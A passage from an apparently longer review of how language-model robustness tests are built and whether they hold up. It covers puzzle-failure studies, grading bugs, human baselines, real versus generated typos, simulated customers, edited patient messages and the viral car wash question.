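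Shojaee and colleagues gave a weaker reply to another criticism, that the models failed because they choose tokens partly at random, which makes an error likely in a long list of moves. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to remove the randomness, and it failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with normal settings. But a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same reply every time, and each number of disks has only one starting position, so the experiment amounts to about one attempt per size.

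A small, constant error rate would also produce a sudden collapse in accuracy. A model that gets each move right 99.33% of the time would solve 43% of puzzles with seven disks (127 moves), 18% with eight, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, so the real error rate was not quite constant, and larger puzzles evidently caused some additional trouble.

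### Which findings survived

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so output length couldn't be a problem. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models never reached their 30,000-token limit on the same puzzle.

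The Hanoi failures are therefore real for 2025 models that have to write out every move. Neither experiment rules out compounding errors as a cause, because one bad move still spoils the solution even when it is delivered in parts. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine puzzle types, also notes that errors compound rapidly as the number of disks grows.

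In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini took as many as 100 pairs across in a boat for four when given only solvable puzzles. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds because one pair can stay with the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few moves are safe. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, which most of the models Apple tested had failed to solve. The number of pairs was thus a poor measure of difficulty, and the early failures did not extend to every reasoning model.

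The decline in reasoning near the point of failure reappeared when Gemini solved Tower of Hanoi in parts, but not when two copies took turns. The finding that giving models a solution method doesn't help them is better supported for Tower of Hanoi than for Checkers Jumping. The Checkers prompt described a trial-and-error search, so the models still had to find the solution themselves. *LEAD* (2026) tests this more fairly by including the best strategy for each puzzle in the prompt.

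The broad conclusion about barriers to reasoning has the least support. A model that follows the right method but makes a mistake once in 150 moves would fail these puzzles in much the same way. Error rates have since fallen, and GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps of an easier task in one reply, more than the 2,047 moves required to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 11 disks.

### Different answers to the same question

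An edit can seem to change a model's answer when the answer would have changed anyway. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 business research articles was true.

| Model | Right all ten times | Wrong all ten times | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2024) | 66.3% | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 72.9% | 13.9% | 13.2% |

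Washington State University's press release *AI gets a D* highlights the study's 73% figure, which leaves out the hypotheses ChatGPT got wrong every time. When those are included, ChatGPT was consistent on 86.8% of the hypotheses in 2025.

Suppose a tester asked GPT-5 mini each question twice, once in its original form and once with an edit that had no effect. At most about half of the mixed questions would get a different answer the second time, so up to about 7% of all answers would change. The average score would stay level, because as many answers would change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. But if the tester kept only the questions the model got right the first time, accuracy would seem to fall from 100% to as low as about 95%.

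A program can also be consistent without knowing the answers. In 2025 ChatGPT was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported, because it usually answered "true". Its overall accuracy was 80%, so at most about 24% of the hypotheses were unsupported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least about 76% with perfect consistency, so Cicek and colleagues' baseline of 50%, the score they use for guessing, is too low. They also acknowledge that a published result doesn't prove a hypothesis true or false, so the answer key is uncertain.

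### Refusals, unreadable replies and edits that never arrive

If an edit makes a model refuse another 10% of questions, its accuracy can fall by up to 10 points even if its reasoning is as good as before. For example, refusals accounted for most of Claude Opus 4.6's drop in accuracy on the rearranged competition problems. Replies that a grading program can't parse have the same effect.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, looked for such faults in their own tests of two small open-weight models from 2024. On a benchmark about common misconceptions, their program found an answer in only 44% of one model's replies and counted the rest as wrong. Edits that changed the style of the replies also changed how often the program found an answer, so the scores depended partly on the program's ability to extract answers.

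Another fault made the models look robust. An edit was supposed to change the labels of the answer options, but it changed a part of the data that the scoring program didn't use, so on two benchmarks every "edited" prompt was identical to the original. Li and colleagues introduced a new bug while fixing this. The program searched for two particular answers among the 50 most probable next tokens, usually found neither, and fell back on a default, so the edits appeared to have exactly zero effect.

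A high score can mean the opposite of what it seems to. One test used pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the program counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice. A model that scored 99% therefore looked very fair, but it had chosen the stereotyped sentence almost every time. All of these faults come from one small project, so they don't show how common such faults are, but several produced numbers that a reader would have had no reason to doubt.

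### Would people also do worse?

Even with a perfect key, an edit can make a question harder for anyone, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic probably did. Human scores on the same items help to separate this from a weakness peculiar to models. One simple measure subtracts people's loss from the model's loss:

excess loss = (model on seeds − model on altered items) − (people on seeds − people on altered items)

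Subtracting people's drop in score from the models' drop gives 39.0 − 13.1 = 25.9 points for Jia and Liang's worst-case sentences, so the systems of 2017 had a problem that people mostly did not share. For the respelled linguistics puzzles that Khouja and colleagues gave to people, the difference is only 5.8 − 5.7 = 0.1 points for reasoning models.

Human results can also change how we interpret a comparison between two exams. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 AIME, while human contestants did better. The models' lower scores are therefore more likely due to contamination of the 2024 exam than to the 2025 exam being harder, though different people took the exam each year.

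Having people check test items doesn't automatically produce a human score. For *INFACT* (2026), three people answered altered questions about videos without seeing the key. They judged at least 98.5% of the questions answerable, and their majority answer matched the original key for at least 99.5% of those. This is good evidence that the edits preserved the answers, but it can't show how often one person would be wrong, because a majority vote hides individual mistakes.

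### Training on the test method

A program that generates unlimited test questions with answers can also generate unlimited training data. If a model has trained on such data, testing it with new numbers offers little protection, because it has practised the type of question and not just particular examples. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models on generated Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to seven or eight disks and tested them on larger ones. After such training, a good score on Tower of Hanoi does not show that a model can solve an unfamiliar puzzle by planning. Some puzzles are probably easier to learn than others. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that the limit on what a model can learn depends on how local the effect of each move is, how many moves are possible, and how quickly solutions lengthen as the puzzle grows.

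Training on altered or joined text can teach a model the intended skill or only a way to pass the test. Training on joined problems made one model better at single problems too, but Jia and Liang's retrained system had apparently just learned to ignore the last sentence of the passage. Morris and colleagues trained a classifier on altered reviews, and it became no more robust to new alterations.

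These experiments show what training on a test method can do, but they don't show that the makers of commercial chatbots do it. Land and Bikel found a suggestive case among reward models, which score other models' replies during training. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Better judgement can't explain this. The model may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it towards them, and Land and Bikel can't tell which. Faulty items, once identified, can therefore help testers detect contamination.

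### Checks for each fault

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong key or changed meaning | People answer a random sample, and every item that strong models miss, without seeing the key |
| Impossible puzzle | A program solves each puzzle before any model attempts it |
| Edit that never reaches the model | The tester compares the exact prompts for the seed and the altered item |
| Chance variation | The tester repeats the seed and subtracts the changes between identical runs from those after the edit |
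| Refusals and format errors | The tester counts right, wrong, refused, cut-off and unreadable replies separately |
| Harder questions | People answer both the seeds and the altered items |
| Training on the method | The tester keeps some types of edit unpublished and compares scores on published and unpublished types |

Models can do part of the checking, preferably models other than the one that generated the items, since that model tends to repeat its own errors. *DecisionRobust* (2026) required two outside models to recover the right answer from an altered item without seeing the key, and a person then reviewed every text edit. This removes most wrong keys, but it also removes sound questions that the checking models cannot answer, so the test may miss weaknesses that many models share.

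An unanswerable item can still be used. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) suggests changing its answer key to "not available" and telling models in the prompt that some questions have no answer.

Statistics can help people decide which items to read first. Truong and colleagues flag questions on which generally successful models do worse than unsuccessful ones, and up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. Land and Bikel use a more detailed formula for the chance that a model's answer matches the key:

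P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply P changes with ability. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so P moves from c for a very weak model to d for a very strong one. A sound question should have d close to 1. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models match it less often, and d should be close to 0. Land and Bikel fit the formula with each value of d and flag the question if 0 fits better.

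Of their 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong answer keys. However, they mostly relied on strong language models to decide which keys were wrong, so this figure partly measures how well such models agree with one another. With altered questions, strong models can also be more prone than weaker ones to some real mistakes, such as answering a question that has a fact missing. The method could flag the items that reveal this weakness, so a person has to make the final decision about each flagged item.

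A tester should also recalculate the results without the doubtful items. *FaithformBench* (2026) altered 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning to make them invalid, but model judges found that 2.2% were still valid. Leaving these out changed no model's main score by more than 0.01 on any dataset. *EST-PRM* (2026) instead excluded faulty items before calculating its results, after three experts had checked 500 altered solutions without knowing which kind of edit each contained.

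## Whether generated tests predict failures in real use

A tester can check whether models that lose more accuracy on generated text also fail more often on text that people write. The tester would take, say, twenty models and measure how much accuracy each one loses on questions with typos added by a program, and how much it loses on questions with typos made by users. If the models that lose more on the program's typos also tend to lose more on the users' typos, the correlation is high, and the tester can use the generated test to identify the models that will fail more often in use.

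The two losses can be highly correlated and still differ in size. For example, three models might lose 5, 10 and 15 points on generated typos but only 1, 2 and 3 points on real ones. The correlation would be 1, but the generated test would overstate every loss fivefold. Such a test would be useful for choosing between models but would poorly predict how often any of them will fail.

Researchers have seldom collected both losses for many models. One obstacle is that real text doesn't come with a clean version, so somebody who finds a misspelled message in a log has to work out what the writer meant. Comparing generated questions with human-written benchmarks is easier, though answering benchmark questions isn't real use either. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two when Llama 4 Maverick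 wrote the questions, but 0.74 when GPT-4.1 mini wrote them. Gill and colleagues concluded that generated questions can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

### Misspellings by programs and by people

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared how artificial and human errors affected three translation systems, all far smaller than today's models. They made one kind of artificial noise by replacing a letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard. For natural noise, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' essays, then replaced every word that had a misspelling in the collection. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. The table shows how many points each system lost when translating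 into English.

| System | German, wrong keys | German, human errors | Czech, wrong keys | Czech, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 28.4 | 20.8 | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| char2char | 27.0 | 17.3 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Nematus | 33.6 | 23.5 | 28.2 | 17.8 |

In German, the systems ranked in the same order under both kinds of error, but in Czech, charCNN and char2char changed places. Three systems are far too few to establish a correlation. Wrong keys also lowered scores so much that the losses partly reflect the starting scores. In German, for example, Nematus fell from 34.2 to 0.6, losing almost its entire score.

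Training charCNN on French text with wrong keys did not improve its score on human errors, which was 16.9 after this training and 17.4 without it. The trained model scored 38.9 on text with wrong keys. Training on human errors raised the score on human errors to 36.0. To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German human errors and found two common kinds that their programs did not produce. In 34% the writer had followed the sound of the word, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and in 32% a letter was missing, as in "Babysiter".

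Imitating human errors more closely helps to some extent. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on a mix of four kinds of artificial error recovered 20% of the loss from human errors in Czech and 50% in German. But the same method made no significant difference on MTNT, a test built from Reddit comments. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tests 18 open-weight models with a program that generates typos based on each language's keyboard layout. The program should imitate typing slips well, but not the mistakes of writers who don't know how to spell a word.

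In 2017, Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems on "natural noise", meaning errors that people had made. But they inserted these errors into 40% to 51% of the words, far more than most writers get wrong, so the scores don't estimate how well the systems translated ordinary messages.

### Edits that people really made

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, built their tests from real Wikipedia edits instead of artificial ones. They took reading benchmarks based on Wikipedia and replaced each paragraph with a later version from its edit history. They kept only questions whose answers still appeared in the new text.

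Sixteen small models trained for the task lost at most about 1.5% of their score on the two versions of SQuAD. Wu and colleagues then searched for questions that such models answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. On one set of these questions, the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. But people who checked a sample of the small models' failures could still find the right answer in only 86% of cases. If the selected questions are faulty at a similar rate, the faults could account for GPT-4o's entire loss. The small loss on the full set is a better guide to the effect of ordinary edits.

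Thirteen language models lost more performance on harder benchmarks. They lost 4% to 13% on average on six of these and 22% on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. The DROP figure is doubtful because an editor who updates a number can change the right answer, and checking that the old answer still appears somewhere in the paragraph doesn't rule this out.

Unlike Belinkov and Bisk, Wu and colleagues found that training on artificial edits made small models more robust to real ones, sometimes more so than training on real edits did. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of real text. Wu and colleagues used edits from Wikipedia, where editors mostly polish and expand paragraphs rather than misspell them. They leave to future research how robustness to artificial edits relates to robustness to real ones.

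### What users leave out

Real requests may differ from test questions more in detail and formality than in spelling. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents with 1,229 problems from two SWE-bench benchmarks, which are based on detailed reports of faults and missing features in real software. Of the real requests, 88% stated only the problem, or the problem and a few minor details, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. In tone, 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

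Kim and colleagues then shortened 381 benchmark problems to match the real requests and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them in a casual style. The average solve rate of seven recent models fell by 6.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3 from 34.1% to 30.1%. The original benchmark was still a good guide to which models were better. The correlation between the original and new scores was 0.98, and the only change in the ranking was that MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second.

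Casual wording alone made little difference. For bug fixes, stating how the program should behave raised success by 8 points, while giving steps to reproduce the fault had no measurable benefit. A test that only added typos or slang to the full problem descriptions would therefore have missed most of the loss.

The 6.4 points are not a direct estimate for real use either. A short request can have several reasonable solutions, but the benchmark still checks for the behaviour that the full description asked for. A real developer can also reply to correct the agent, whereas Kim and colleagues studied only first requests.

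### Simulated customers

Replies matter even more in customer service, where testers often have a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 shop and airline tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated customers. GPT-5.2, the agent serving them, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Simulators tended to be polite and give all the details at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's.

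Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined whether simulated customers at least show which tasks are hard. They chose 18 shop tasks at six levels, from those that GPT-4o never completed in five simulated runs to those it always completed. Their measure of error is

E = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate in simulation, and wᵢ is the level's share of the conversations with people. For participants in the United States, E was 15.1 points. The average success rates were closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. At the level where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. At the level where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

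Chance probably explains some of the gap at the hardest level. Five attempts at a task with a 10% success rate will all fail 59% of the time, and a tester will then record the task as impossible. But at a 30.8% success rate, all five would fail only 16% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single simulated score can't be right for both groups. E was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

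### Patients who write differently

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT (2025) tested whether the way a patient writes affects medical advice. They used 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 cancer cases with patient messages written by GPT-4. They made nine kinds of edits, including adding typos, extra spaces, uncertain language and colourful language, and swapping or removing signs of the patient's gender. The edits were meant to leave the medical facts unchanged, unlike those in the altered ethics dilemmas that Mount Sinai described.

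GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all from before 2025, replied to the messages. The smaller Llama model then labeled each reply by whether it advised managing at home, visiting a clinician, or using a resource such as a lab test. To allow for chance, the researchers subtracted the changes they got from rerunning the original messages. The table shows the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

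| Edit | Any change | Change to less care | Wrong change to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

(The last column covers only cases with a clinician's answer, so its values can exceed those in the column before it.) The 7 to 9 percent figures include changes towards both more and less care, but MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes them as an increase in suggestions to manage at home. Typos, for example, often changed the advice but hardly moved it towards less care.

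The advice got worse for women more often than for men. With extra spaces added, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients, and under most edits they more often failed to send women to a clinician when they should have. These comparisons rest on few patients. Clinicians' answers were available for only 60% of the Reddit questions and 80% of the cancer cases, and running each message three times through four models produced more replies without adding patients. The study also tried to represent people with health anxiety or limited English, but it did so only by editing messages and didn't compare messages written by these people with messages from anyone else.

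In a second experiment, the same models diagnosed 1,333 cases, and the edits lowered accuracy by about 7 points. The average loss was 7.5 points on plain case descriptions and 7.6 in conversations of several turns, so the figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' claim that conversation makes the problem worse.

Some of the edits are more realistic than others. The typo program changed or inserted letters at random, producing phrases such as "the pastV feWw days", but few people type capitals in the middle of words. Extra spaces could also fall inside words. To make the language more colourful, the smaller Llama model added expressions from a list, such as "good heavens" and "woah". Writing everything in lower case is probably the most realistic edit, because many people do it. It also led to more wrong advice to manage at home.

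According to MIT News, follow-up work found that the same edits did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, which makes it less likely that the edits obscured the medical facts. Gourabathina and colleagues write that they aimed to show that responses change, not that any particular change will reliably occur. They plan to add edits made by people.

### The car wash question

In early 2026, a question posted on the social network Mastodon spread widely. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the person who posted the question had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes similar replies from Gemini and DeepSeek,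 and suggests that the stated distance leads the models to overlook the unstated need for the car.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models by comparing the probabilities of the two answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score s means that a model favours walking. Six models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to 1). The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, with an average of −2.4 (about 11 to 1). Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving. When the distance varied, the scores followed much the same curve as they did for a question about going to a coffee shop, so the models were apparently treating the car wash as an ordinary short trip.

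That experiment measured the answer immediately after the question, so the models had no room to reason first. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the scientist Chris Hay said that the models that failed were typically small or had "thinking" switched off. The article gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible, since a model that writes out the steps of the trip might take into account that the car is still at home.

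How often a model fails a question also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving, the correct answer, in all 100 runs when the added instructions consisted only of a reasoning framework called STAR. When two longer prompts included the same framework, the model chose driving in 6 of 20 runs with one and in none of 20 with the other.

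People shared this question because models got it wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models fail at common sense in general. Suppose people try 10,000 trick questions on a model and post only the failures. They will have 500 failures to post if the model fails 5% of the questions, and 50 if it fails 0.5%. Either way, the question that goes viral is one the model failed. Asking that question another hundred times gives a precise failure rate for it, but doesn't show how often the model fails the other 9,999.

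The question's fame also makes it less useful for later tests. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said in the same article that it no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. A correct answer today may therefore be recalled from training, so a tester would need new questions about errands in which the person has to bring something along.

### Whether a failure can happen and how often it does

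One sound example is enough to show that a failure is possible. The question must make sense, the answer key must be right, and the failure should recur when the tester repeats the question. The example still counts even if the tester searched thousands of questions to find it, or if no user would ever ask it. The car wash question meets these conditions, and so do many of the edited patient messages.

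To estimate how often a failure happens in real use, a tester needs a random sample of users' actual messages. If the model fails on 30 of 1,000 sampled messages, the estimated failure rate is 3%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If it fails on none of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have no failures in 300 messages only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

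A generated test can contribute to such an estimate if the tester also knows how common each kind of text is:

extra failure rate = Σ wₜ × fₜ

Here wₜ is the share of real messages of type t, and fₜ is how much more often the model fails on them. In the patient study, colourful language raised the rate of wrong advice to manage at home by 5.9 percentage points. If 5% of patients write like that, the rate over all patients rises by 0.3 points, and if half do, it rises by about 3. The study estimates fₜ but not wₜ. Its estimate applies to real messages only if colourful language written by patients affects models in the same way as colourful language written by Llama.

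The mix of edits in a test matters because their effects depend on the task. *FLUKE* (2025) found that natural-sounding edits exposed failures more often on average than corrupted spelling did, whereas in Brittlebench typos hurt performance more than paraphrases did. A test that weights every kind of edit equally will match real use only by chance.

Rare failures are hard to find in random samples of real messages. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 100,000 messages, a tester would have to grade 300,000 messages to expect three cases, and real messages don't come with correct answers to grade against. With generated tests, testers can look for such a failure directly. Zhou and colleagues suggest a compromise for customer service. Testers first compare agents broadly using simulated customers, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

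Something similar would work for typos. Romanou and colleagues cite the noise in real users' questions as a reason for Brittlebench. A tester could collect a few hundred misspelled questions from logs, have people write corrected versions and answers, and give both versions to the eight models that Brittlebench covers. Eight models would allow only a rough correlation between these results and Brittlebench's, so adding more would help.
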